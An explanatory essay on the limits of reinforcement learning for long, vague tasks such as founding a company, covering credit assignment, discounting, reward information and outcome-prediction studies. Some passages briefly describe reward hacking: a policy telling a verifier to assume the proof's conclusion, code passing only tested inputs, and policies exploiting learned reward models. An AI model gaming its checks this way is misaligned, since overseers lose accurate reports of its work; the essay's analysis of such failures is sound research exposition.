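# Reinforcement learning on vague tasks with distant outcomes, and the limits of self-play

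## What reinforcement learning needs from a task, and what founding a company fails to supply

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. In the 2010s the method produced programs that played Atari games, Go and Dota 2 at human level or better. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have also relied on it to teach language models to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming.

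A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of mostly human text, which pulls it towards reproducing what people already write. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards results. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that it could therefore take a model far past human performance wherever a computer can grade the results. But the result of founding a company comes years later, depends a good deal on luck, and means different things to different people. Whether reinforcement learning can teach such a skill depends on what the method needs from a task.

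### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nathan Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a small programming exercise as an example. The model is asked to write a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number (in the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each number is the sum of the two before it). A unit test, a short program that runs the model's code on inputs with known answers, then checks that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The attempt scores 1 if all the checks pass and 0 if any fails.

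The model in training is the *policy*: a rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far. Here the action is the next token, and the observation is the instruction plus the code already on the page. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the score, is an *episode*. The score is the *reward*, the number that training tries to raise, and when an automatic check computes it, researchers speak of a *verifiable reward*. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) writes the aim of training as a formula, which in simplified notation is

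J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where x is a programming problem, y is the program that the policy writes for it, R is the reward, θ stands for the policy's adjustable internal numbers, and E is the average over problems and programs. Training changes θ so as to raise J.

The algorithm changes the policy by comparing attempts at the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The policy attempted each question 16 times. The algorithm took each attempt's reward, subtracted the average of the 16, and divided by their standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*, which determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that attempt. Suppose 4 of 16 Fibonacci programs pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage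 of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The policy shifts towards the four that passed. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Partial credit reduces the problem. Some developers reward the share of tests that a program passes, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies a similar idea to verifiers, which are programs that check proofs that code meets its specification. Its reward is the weighted fraction of the proof's obligations that an attempt meets, and models trained on it did better than models trained on pass or fail alone. The paper also describes how a policy can cheat a verifier, most simply by instructing it to assume what the proof should establish.

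Cheating is possible because the reward differs from the *outcome*, which is what the task's owner ultimately wants. The owner of the Fibonacci exercise wants a function that is right for every n, but a program that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and 7 for everything else would still earn full reward. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that a test-based reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and their expected answers are trustworthy.

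Two distances separate a decision from the reward that reflects it. The *horizon* is the number of actions between them, and the *delay* is the calendar time. Both are tiny for the Fibonacci function. Late in its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens on a question before a program checked its answer, which is a long horizon with a short delay. Proposing a diet has a short horizon and a long delay. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), points out that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether the diet benefits a population would take years. Faster computers can generate the tokens sooner but can't shorten the wait for the diet's results.

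### What the loop assumes

The loop uses a large number of attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lambert notes that this kind of training can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

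Training can take millions of attempts, and each needs a score, so scoring has to be cheap. If a person must check every attempt, Toner observes, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and graders for harder tasks are scarcer and slower. With automatic grading, computing power becomes the main limit. The score also has to be correct, because training will widen any gap between reward and outcome. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned scoring model to grade R1-Zero's reasoning because it had seen policies exploit such models during long runs. For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, the company ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* calls going further an open challenge.

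Each attempt should also begin from the same state. A robot's workbench, unlike a programming problem, takes work to reset. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared training with and without resets. When the experimenters reset the scene between attempts, policies earned high reward in training whether they worked from images or from a compact numerical description of the scene. Without resets, only the policies with the numerical description did so, and even they performed very poorly when tested afterwards. Simulators avoid this problem, but many real systems have none, as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, and building one can be extremely difficult. Without a simulator, the learner has to do all its exploring on the real system.

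Finally, the score should arrive soon after each attempt. DeepSeek had not applied reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale because evaluating each attempt took too long, and it reported no great improvement over its earlier model in that area. Yet waiting for computers to finish running takes much less time than waiting for customers to decide.

Others have drawn up similar lists. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), asks for an environment that is resettable, efficient (it allows many attempts) and rewardable. Wei wants agreement about what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, a score that closely tracks quality, and a way to rank solutions from better to worse. He also proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a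 rule of thumb, and Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so this evidence includes few of the cases that would test the law.

### A company judged after seven years

Suppose a developer gives a model some capital, a bank account and an email address, and tells it to found a company. Seven years later, the developer assigns a reward of 1 if the company is still operating and profitable, and 0 otherwise.

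One episode now lasts seven years. A training run with as many steps as R1-Zero's would take 72,800 years and 5.3 million companies if each step had to wait for the previous step's results. The developer could start the 512 companies of a single step at the same time, but each would need its own capital, and many would compete for the same customers and staff, so one company's success would cause another's failure. Nobody can reset the market for a second try. The task poses five separate difficulties, and a remedy for one may leave the other four in place.

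The first is the long horizon. If the model takes 50 actions each working day (an email, a price change, a job offer), it takes nearly 90,000 in seven years, and the only feedback on them is a single number at the end. Working out which earlier actions caused a good or bad result is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the horizon lengthens.

The delay would be a problem even if the founder made only one decision. A model that started a company at the end of 2019 would receive its score at the end of 2026. By then, no developer would want to train a model older than GPT-3, and the lesson would be about the market of 2019.

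Even when an outcome arrives, luck makes it a weak signal of skill. If a good founder's companies succeed 15% of the time and a mediocre founder's 10%, and each starts one company, there is a 78% chance that they get the same result, usually failure, and an 8.5% chance that only the mediocre founder succeeds. Poker also involves a lot of luck, but a hand takes minutes, the rules determine who won, and a player can average out the luck over thousands of hands.

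A founder cannot repeat the attempt to build a company. This is a problem even when results come quickly. A firm can count a new product's launch-day sales by midnight, but it can introduce that product to the public only once. A second attempt at the same company would meet customers who remember the first and competitors who have copied it. DeepSeek's method, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, cannot learn from a single attempt, because the average is that attempt's own reward and the difference is always zero. Other algorithms replace the group with a *value function*, a learned prediction of the total future reward from a given situation. But a value function also has to learn from rewards, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes that learning as inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end.

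The goal is vague. "Alive and profitable after seven years" is easy to check, but few owners would accept it as a full account of what they wanted. A company can make a profit by hiding fees from its customers. It can break the law in year two and escape notice until year eight. It can survive for seven years on investors' money without earning a profit, or serve its customers well and disappear in year five because a larger firm has bought it. Profit, survival, lawful conduct and benefit to customers are all reasonable things to want, and anyone who combines them into a single reward has to decide in advance how much of one to give up for another. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for this kind of training, said that people can often judge afterwards what an agent should have done, even if they could not have written it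 down as an objective beforehand.

A task can have many right answers without having a vague goal, though the two are easily confused. Toner illustrates the difference with two examples. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run an experiment to find it. A poem that must fit stated constraints has no single correct answer, yet checking a given poem against them is fairly easy. The poem is therefore the better training task, though the chemistry question is more objective. If the task is instead to write a moving poem, the goal is vague again.

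Most of these problems were known before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists nine obstacles to using the method outside simulations. Founding a company combines several of them: few samples, long or unknown delays, systems that change over time, and goals that are multiple or poorly specified.

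### Other routes to the skill

If nobody can run reinforcement learning on real companies, a model might still learn to found one indirectly. Toner focuses on two questions about how far that could go: where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement in the graded areas will carry over to other tasks.

Toner expects developers to try every available method of grading, including using language models as judges, which can evaluate almost anything but may not judge it by what matters. On spillover, she points to habits that models seem to have learned from mathematics and code and that should be widely useful, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, or breaking a problem into parts. She also stresses that researchers understand little about when such habits carry over. She guesses that automatic grading will reach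 some further domains, though only a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that spillover will then be strong enough for small, hand-made datasets to cover the rest. "Small" could mean hundreds or thousands of examples per domain, but Toner leaves open whether a domain is as broad as managing an online business or as narrow as booking a flight. Whether this approach could work for founding companies depends almost entirely on that breadth, because a few hundred examples of building a company over seven years would be much harder to produce than a few hundred examples of booking a flight.

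In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert considered a more direct approach, which keeps the training loop but uses tasks with much sparser rewards and feedback that takes hours or days. At the time, models training on mathematics and code generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. The proposed tasks would need 1 million to 100 million.

The case in favour rests largely on precedent. Researchers once thought that models would need scores for their intermediate steps to get good at mathematics and code, but the simpler method of rewarding only the final answer prevailed. The same could happen again if algorithms can overcome two obstacles. They would have to extract a useful training signal for millions of tokens from one reward at the end. They would also have to learn from attempts that finish at different times, after the policy that produced them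 has changed. Lambert thinks the sparse reward is the harder problem, and warns that training could reinforce undesirable intermediate steps that are hard to detect.

Lambert, however, doubts that anyone knows how to set up rewards that make a model meaningfully better at long tasks. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that browses the web at length and writes a report. OpenAI said it had trained the system on browsing and tool-use tasks with the methods behind o1. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the individual steps more robust, and that the long behaviour came from prompting and from letting the model run for longer. He is inferring this from a short company announcement, and Toner, looking at the same product, could not tell whether it showed new grading or spillover. Lambert's other objection is better supported. Reinforcement learning has always needed many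 tries, in parallel or in succession, and harder problems allow fewer of them in the real world. He was slightly pessimistic overall, partly because the research was starting to resemble complex robotics, where training the whole behaviour by reinforcement learning is not the leading method.

Both pieces are now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so the numbers are dated, but the question is still open. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), published in June 2026, tests agents by having them run a simulated startup for 500 days. It still describes agents as becoming proficient at short, isolated tasks, and the broader mix of skills as largely untested. Lambert's hard case, feedback that takes hours or days, is also very short compared with seven years.

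One proposed way around scarce feedback is *self-play*, in which a model trains with a copy or earlier version of itself as the opponent, partner or task-setter. The model then generates its own practice, and each new episode requires computing power instead of years, capital or human attention.

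## How long tasks weaken the learning signal

Even if episodes required only computing power, a policy might need an impractical number of them. The number depends on how much the policy learns from each episode, and it learns very little from a long one with a single reward at the end.

### One reward for every action

The algorithms that train language models estimate a *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's internal numbers, θ, so as to raise its expected reward. For one episode with T actions, the estimate is

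g = A × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

Here s₁ is what the policy had observed before its first action, a₁ is the action it took, and π(a₁ | s₁) is the probability it assigned to that action. Each ∇ log π is the direction of change in θ that most quickly makes its action more likely. A is the episode's advantage, which is negative if the episode scored below average. The algorithm averages g over many episodes and moves θ a little in the direction of that average.

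A is outside the brackets, so it is the same for every action in the episode. Suppose a company's founder hires an excellent engineer in the first year and picks a pointless fight with a supplier in the second. The update makes both decisions more likely if the company succeeds and less likely if it fails.

Over enough episodes these errors cancel. Companies with excellent engineers succeed more often, so the hire receives more pushes up than down. For a decision that makes no difference, such as the font on an invoice, the pushes balance, but only on average. In any one batch, the successful companies will happen to have used some font more often, and the update will make that font more likely. Every irrelevant action adds another random push. If the pushes are independent, their variances add, so a hundred times as many irrelevant actions produce a hundred times the variance. The algorithm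 then needs a hundred times as many episodes to estimate the engineer's effect as precisely as before.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked this out for a simple case. They used a setting h, the horizon, to control how far back the algorithm spreads the credit for each reward. The covariance matrix of the policy gradient, which measures the noise in the estimate, is then approximately

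Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task, Π is the noise from imperfect credit assignment, and neither depends on h. When h is 1, each reward goes only to the action just before it, and the bracket is zero. When h is 10 the bracket is 8.1, and when h is 256 it is about 254. A larger batch of episodes can compensate exactly for a larger variance, so the amount of experience that training requires should rise with h along a straight line that starts above zero.

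To test this, the researchers trained policies to label handwritten digits. At each step the policy saw a random digit and immediately received a reward of 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. The task had no real delay, but the algorithm created a long horizon by also crediting each reward to earlier answers that could not have affected it. The researchers varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions a policy needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training digits. The count closely followed a straight line as h increased, though less so for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons the count fell as h rose, which the researchers suspected was due to poorly tuned training settings.

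The formula assumes that timesteps are independent, meaning that what the policy sees next doesn't depend on what it just saw or did. That is true of random digits but of very few real tasks. A price rise in March changes who is still a customer in April, and a founder who spends all the money in the first year has none left for the second. Independence also removes the need to explore. A policy that guesses digits at random is right about one time in ten, so it always has some successes to learn from, whereas a novice founder might never find a sequence of actions that leads to a profitable company. Hilton and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out exploration. Their straight line therefore describes only the extra noise from a long horizon, in a setting without the other difficulties.

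### When every step has to succeed

If a single failed step ruins the episode, the number of attempts needed for each success can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time will get 500 steps in a row right with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. It needs about 150 attempts for each success at 500 steps and about 23,000 at 1,000 steps. With DeepSeek's GRPO method, about nine in ten groups of 16 attempts at the 500-step task would contain no success and so provide no learning signal. If the policy got each step right 99.9% of the time, 61% of the 500-step attempts would succeed.

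This calculation applies to the steps a company can't do without, such as building a product that works or raising money before the cash runs out. It doesn't apply to all 90,000 of a founder's actions, since few companies fail because of one bad email. If a company has an 80% chance of completing each of ten essential steps, it has an 11% chance of completing them all.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) consider a task of this type with n sub-problems. The policy solves each one with probability p, provided it has solved those that come before it in the chain of reasoning. They prove that if the only reward is for solving everything, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient (its average divided by its standard deviation) shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). In the version they analyse, failed episodes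 earn zero and contribute nothing to the estimate. Successes make up pⁿ of the episodes, so the average shrinks in proportion to pⁿ, while the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to p^(n/2). Making up for the lower ratio takes about 1/pⁿ times as many episodes, which is the factor of 150 in the 500-step example.

With partial credit, the ratio falls more slowly or not at all. If the reward is the fraction of sub-problems solved and all the actions share it, the ratio falls as 1/√n under some further conditions. If each turn receives credit for its own progress, the ratio stays roughly constant when every sub-problem depends on the one before, and grows as √n when the sub-problems are independent. The proof assumes that p is the same for every sub-problem and that success at one is statistically independent of success at another.

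*Progressive point matching* gives this kind of credit when a task isn't divided into turns. A language model lists the intermediate results in a reference solution. As the policy works on the problem, a second model counts how many of these results the policy has reached, and each segment of the attempt gets credit equal to the increase in the count. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every result on the list, so the policy isn't penalized for taking a different route.

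The researchers tried the method on synthetic mathematics problems of adjustable length, with a small model and a fixed training budget of 400 million tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit, shared by the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
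| Partial credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding only the final answer was enough and crediting each segment did slightly worse, but on the longest problems, segment credit was the only method that improved results much. The gain from segment credit nearly vanished when the researchers left out the final-answer reward, which they normally added to it, or when they divided advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

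A harder test used 382 real mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. Rewarding only the final answer left the success rate at 0.4%. Progressive point matching raised it to 3.5%, and raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 2.3% to 14.8%. With an easier set of problems, the advantage was small, at 45.9% on held-out problems against 44.1% for GRPO. The policy trained with partial credit did slightly worse than GRPO on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. So the method helps most where successes are too rare to learn from, as they are for a novice founder.

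But a founder has no reference solution. The method also treats progress as permanent, which is reasonable in mathematics, where a proved lemma stays proved, but a company can win its hundredth customer in May and lose thirty customers by August. Fu and colleagues say the method still has to be tested on much longer tasks, such as programming with agents that work over many turns.

### What discounting saves and what it costs

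Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit the noise by *discounting*. For each step between an action and a later reward, they multiply the reward by a factor γ, usually slightly below 1. The total that counts towards the action at time t is then

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where R_{t+1} is the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.99 per day. A reward loses half its weight in 69 days. After seven years, or 2,555 days, its weight is 0.99²⁵⁵⁵, about 7 in a trillion. A company worth a billion dollars at that point would count for 0.7 cents on the day of its founding, and a policy that maximised the discounted total would be right to give up the company for a penny.

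Discounting therefore changes the goal. A founder trained this way would neglect anything that pays off slowly, such as research or a reputation for honesty. Without discounting, the goal is right, but each reward is credited to every earlier action, which brings back all the credit-assignment noise that discounting removed. GRPO does not discount, and gives all the tokens in an attempt the same advantage.

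The formula from the digit experiment, γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), gives a rough idea of the tradeoff between a longer horizon and more noise. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 199 days, and extending the horizon to 2,555 days requires a γ of about 0.9992. The reward at seven years would then keep about 14% of its weight, and the credit-assignment noise would be 13 times as large. That would be worthwhile, but the estimate holds only if each day is independent of the last and the founder makes one decision a day.

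In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) raise another objection to discounting, that it uses closeness in time as a stand-in for relevance. The last few actions before a success get the most credit even if the decisive one came a thousand steps earlier. A policy can learn to correct for this with enough episodes, but longer gaps require more of them.

They instead have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a completed episode, then identify and weight the earlier events that explain its result. A program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, without changing the total. They tested this in Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, with all the rewards for technological progress moved to the end of the episode. PPO, a standard algorithm, stayed close to random play in episodes of 150 to 1,000 steps. The new method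 learned at every length, and at 1,000 steps it scored about twice as high as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model.

The approach works only as well as the explanations. A language model can pick out the relevant step in Crafter without having played the game, because it has already learned that making a pickaxe requires wood. Explaining why a particular company succeeded is much harder, and founders, investors and historians often disagree about it even when they have all the records.

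### How much information a reward carries

Another way to measure the weakness of the signal is to count the bits of information in it, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord does in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A model that is trained to predict text learns from every token. With around 100,000 possible tokens, each one provides at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits for most of the training, because a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per episode. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token if the episode is more than 10,000 tokens long, and at most a millionth of a bit per token if it is a million tokens long.

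An episode provides a full bit only if the policy succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. The 500-step task with a 0.7% success rate provides about 0.06 bits per attempt. A founder with a 10% chance of success gets just under half a bit every seven years.

Experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines fit this count. Its *LoRA Without Regret* compared ordinary training, which changes all of a model's internal numbers, with a method that freezes them and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even the smallest possible add-on, with about 3 million adjustable numbers, did as well as full training. The company estimated that a whole run on one set of problems supplied only 320,000 bits. By the same estimate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied 5.3 million bits. The changes from training could fit in a small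 add-on, as we would expect from the count, though other explanations are possible.

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord examined OpenAI's charts of how o1's score on a mathematics exam rose with computing power. A hundredfold increase in the computing power used for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculated, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This slow improvement seemed consistent with the shortage of information.

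A commenter named Jacob replied that the explanation didn't match the charts. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient throughout training, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. A shallower slope requires efficiency to fall as training goes on. Jacob suggested several reasons it might fall, and thought the clearest was the growing length of episodes. Ord agreed that the theory didn't quite fit, and noted that DeepSeek's model had written steadily longer answers during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing power grows as the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in computing power allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Jacob accepted the calculation, but still expected the overall disadvantage to be smaller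 than Ord had estimated.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, noted a more basic problem, that Ord had little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so he was reading slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved recipe more than doubled the slope of GRPO. But Epoch accepted Ord's observation that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs.

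A different objection to the count itself is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord had acknowledged that it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post from July, bases its full reply to Ord on this point. Its author had at first accepted Ord's reasoning, but then had to explain why reinforcement learning kept succeeding, often with large gains in a few hundred steps and sometimes in as few as ten. The post proposes that most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task and obscures the part that is relevant, whereas a reward carries very little information but all of it is about the task.

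In the post, the author compares reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, which supplies far more bits from the same text. If the number of bits were decisive, imitation should work much better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well. The author calls the theory speculative, but this comparison is some evidence against using bits per token as a measure of progress.

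A more limited version of Ord's argument still holds, and the post endorses it. A few bits of relevant information are enough only when the model is already close to having the skill. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and it provides almost no information if almost no attempts succeed. Developers therefore first train a model on examples that resemble the task, until it succeeds reasonably often.

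A reward is all signal only if it reliably reflects what the policy did. Founding a company also breaks this assumption in the reply, because a company's fate depends heavily on luck. In the earlier comparison of founders who succeed 15% and 10% of the time, the result of a single company carries about half a bit of information, nearly all of it about luck. Only about 0.004 bits help identify which of the two founders is running the company.

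### The horizon length hypothesis

Well before o1, forecasters were trying to estimate how much more training long tasks require. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI would transform the world, based on "biological anchors". She used the human brain to estimate how large a model would have to be, then estimated the computing power needed to train it. One of the multipliers was the "effective horizon length", which covered the length of the feedback loop and other obstacles such as sparse and noisy rewards. She assumed that the amount of training data needed would rise in proportion to it.

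The multiplier could make a great difference. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch, compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback arrives in under a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. The second horizon could be up to 100 million times longer. Taken literally, the hypothesis absurdly implies that a person who could learn to balance a pole in an hour would need more than 11,000 years to learn to run a company.

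The 2023 digit experiment supported the idea that the data requirement rises with the horizon, but not that it rises in strict proportion. Part of the requirement was fixed, so lengthening a short horizon increases the total less than proportionally. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether the fixed amount is ever negligible in realistic tasks. They also found large differences between tasks, which the horizon might help to explain. To use computing power efficiently, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits.

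The researcher at Epoch tentatively concluded that *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gave no practical way to forecast how much compute training would take. One reason was that finding a task's horizon by experiment requires many carefully tuned training runs, and even OpenAI's published estimates of related quantities had turned out to be wrong. The other reason was that developers rarely train a model on a long task from scratch. They can do most of the training on shorter tasks, or on easier versions of the long task, and use the full task only at the end, so multiplying by the full horizon would greatly overestimate the compute needed.

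The researcher still thought the hypothesis might hold for direct training without such shortcuts. But people do learn to run companies, and the post's author suggested, in reply to a comment, that much of their feedback probably arrives far sooner than the final result. For example, a sales call goes badly, or a new employee turns out to be good at the job. Nobody knew how to divide a long task into these shorter feedback loops, or how much each loop contributes to the skill.

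## Waiting for real outcomes, and learning from recorded ones

Breaking a long task into shorter feedback loops would ease credit assignment, but it would not make a company's final result arrive sooner or depend less on luck.

### A reward for a model that no longer exists

If a reward arrives seven years after a decision, the developer will have long since replaced the model that made the decision. The developer can't simply apply the old model's update to the new one, because the new model has different parameters, often arranged differently. The developer can still train the new model on the old decision and its result, but the new model would then be learning from a choice it did not make and might never have made.

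Starting companies continuously doesn't remove the delay. A developer who founded a batch every month would receive results every month after the first seven years, but those results would always be about decisions made seven years earlier.

Markets can change much faster than that. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of companies with venture capital funding, and counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. Of the computer start-ups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. A policy that learned from the 1983 start-ups to found computer companies would have learned something that was true in 1983 but much less so by 1985.

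### How many companies it takes to detect an improvement

Suppose that 10% of the companies founded by one policy succeed, and that a change in training raises the rate to 12%. The developer wants to detect the improvement by having each version found n companies. The usual standards are 5% significance (if the versions were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time) and 80% power (if the improvement is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time). The number of companies for each version is then approximately

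n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, the square bracket is 0.1956 and the denominator is 0.0004, so n is about 3,800. The two versions together need about 7,700 companies. At $100,000 each, the test would cost $770 million and take seven years.

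The number of companies needed depends mostly on the size of the improvement. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 companies per version, while telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700. Training usually proceeds by many small improvements, which take the most companies to detect.

An algorithm can make many small updates on evidence too weak to be statistically significant and let the errors cancel, but that also takes a large number of companies. The formula assumes that the companies' outcomes are independent. If a recession ruins hundreds of them at once, they provide less evidence than hundreds of independent failures would.

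### How well anyone can predict which companies will succeed

If experts could recognise a good company at its founding, a developer could reward the model based on their verdict instead of waiting to see how the company did. Nigeria's YouWiN! programme, the largest business-plan competition in the world, provided a test. It drew 23,844 applications in 2011. After a first screening and a training course, 4,517 applicants submitted detailed plans, averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with experience of Nigerian business scored the plans, usually spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The programme gave 1,200 applicants grants averaging almost $50,000. It chose 480 of these winners by score and the other 720 by lottery from the remaining semi-finalists.

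In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (2019), the economists McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with how more than 2,000 of the businesses were doing three years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grants themselves affected the results. Among non-winners, the scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits. Among winners, they were weakly related to employment, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the size of the grant. Marks for the applicant's "ability to manage", which were one part of the score, predicted all four results among non-winners but none among winners.

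The researchers then gave three machine-learning methods up to 566 facts about each applicant. The methods learned from 80% of the businesses and made predictions for the rest. The table shows how often each approach correctly predicted whether a non-winner would be operating a business after three years.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The more common result, for every applicant | 58.8% |
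| Judges' scores | no better than 58.8% |
| Machine learning | 60.2% to 66.2% |
| A 12-question test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |

The best models typically identified only about 20% of the businesses that would end up in the top tenth, compared with the 10% expected from picking a tenth of the businesses at random.

These applicants had already passed a screening, which probably removed many of the hopeless plans, so the study doesn't show that plan quality is irrelevant. McKenzie and Sansone cite a smaller study in Ghana in which judges' scores had some predictive power. But improving a founder model that was already competent would require fine distinctions between plausible plans, which the judges in Nigeria could not make.

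The grants also show how a reward can reinforce the wrong thing. After three years, 93.6% of the winners were operating a business, compared with 58.4% of the non-winners. But most of the winners had been chosen by lottery, and an earlier analysis of the lottery found that the money itself improved business survival. An algorithm trained only on the outcomes would have reinforced whatever the lottery winners happened to write in their plans.

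A founder's record is somewhat more informative than a plan. Gompers and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, founders who had already taken a company public had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next one, compared with 22% for founders who had failed before and 21% for first-time founders. The gap between founders who had succeeded and those who had failed was eight percentage points. It would have been zero if success were pure luck, and 100 points if success depended only on a fixed skill.

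Some of that gap seems to be due to skill. Founders who had started a company in a promising industry and year tended to choose well again, even after the researchers allowed for differences between industries, and they also outperformed their industry peers the next time. Gompers and colleagues attribute part of this to reputation, since engineers, customers and investors are more willing to commit themselves to someone with a successful record. The reward for a policy's second company would therefore partly reflect how its first had turned out, so the two would not be independent trials.

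### Forecasting without the wait

For some tasks with delayed results, developers can train a model without waiting. They can take an event whose result is already known, hide everything published after some earlier date, and ask the model to estimate how likely the event is as of that date. A program then scores the forecast immediately.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a company will release a product by June. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the company does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast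 of 90% scores 0.25.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative of this score as a reward. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events, and gave it news headlines from before each forecast date. In a second experiment they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the answers. All the test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was settled.

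On 1,265 test questions, the best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had an average Brier score of 0.190. The model had scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Market prices were much more accurate, at 0.151.

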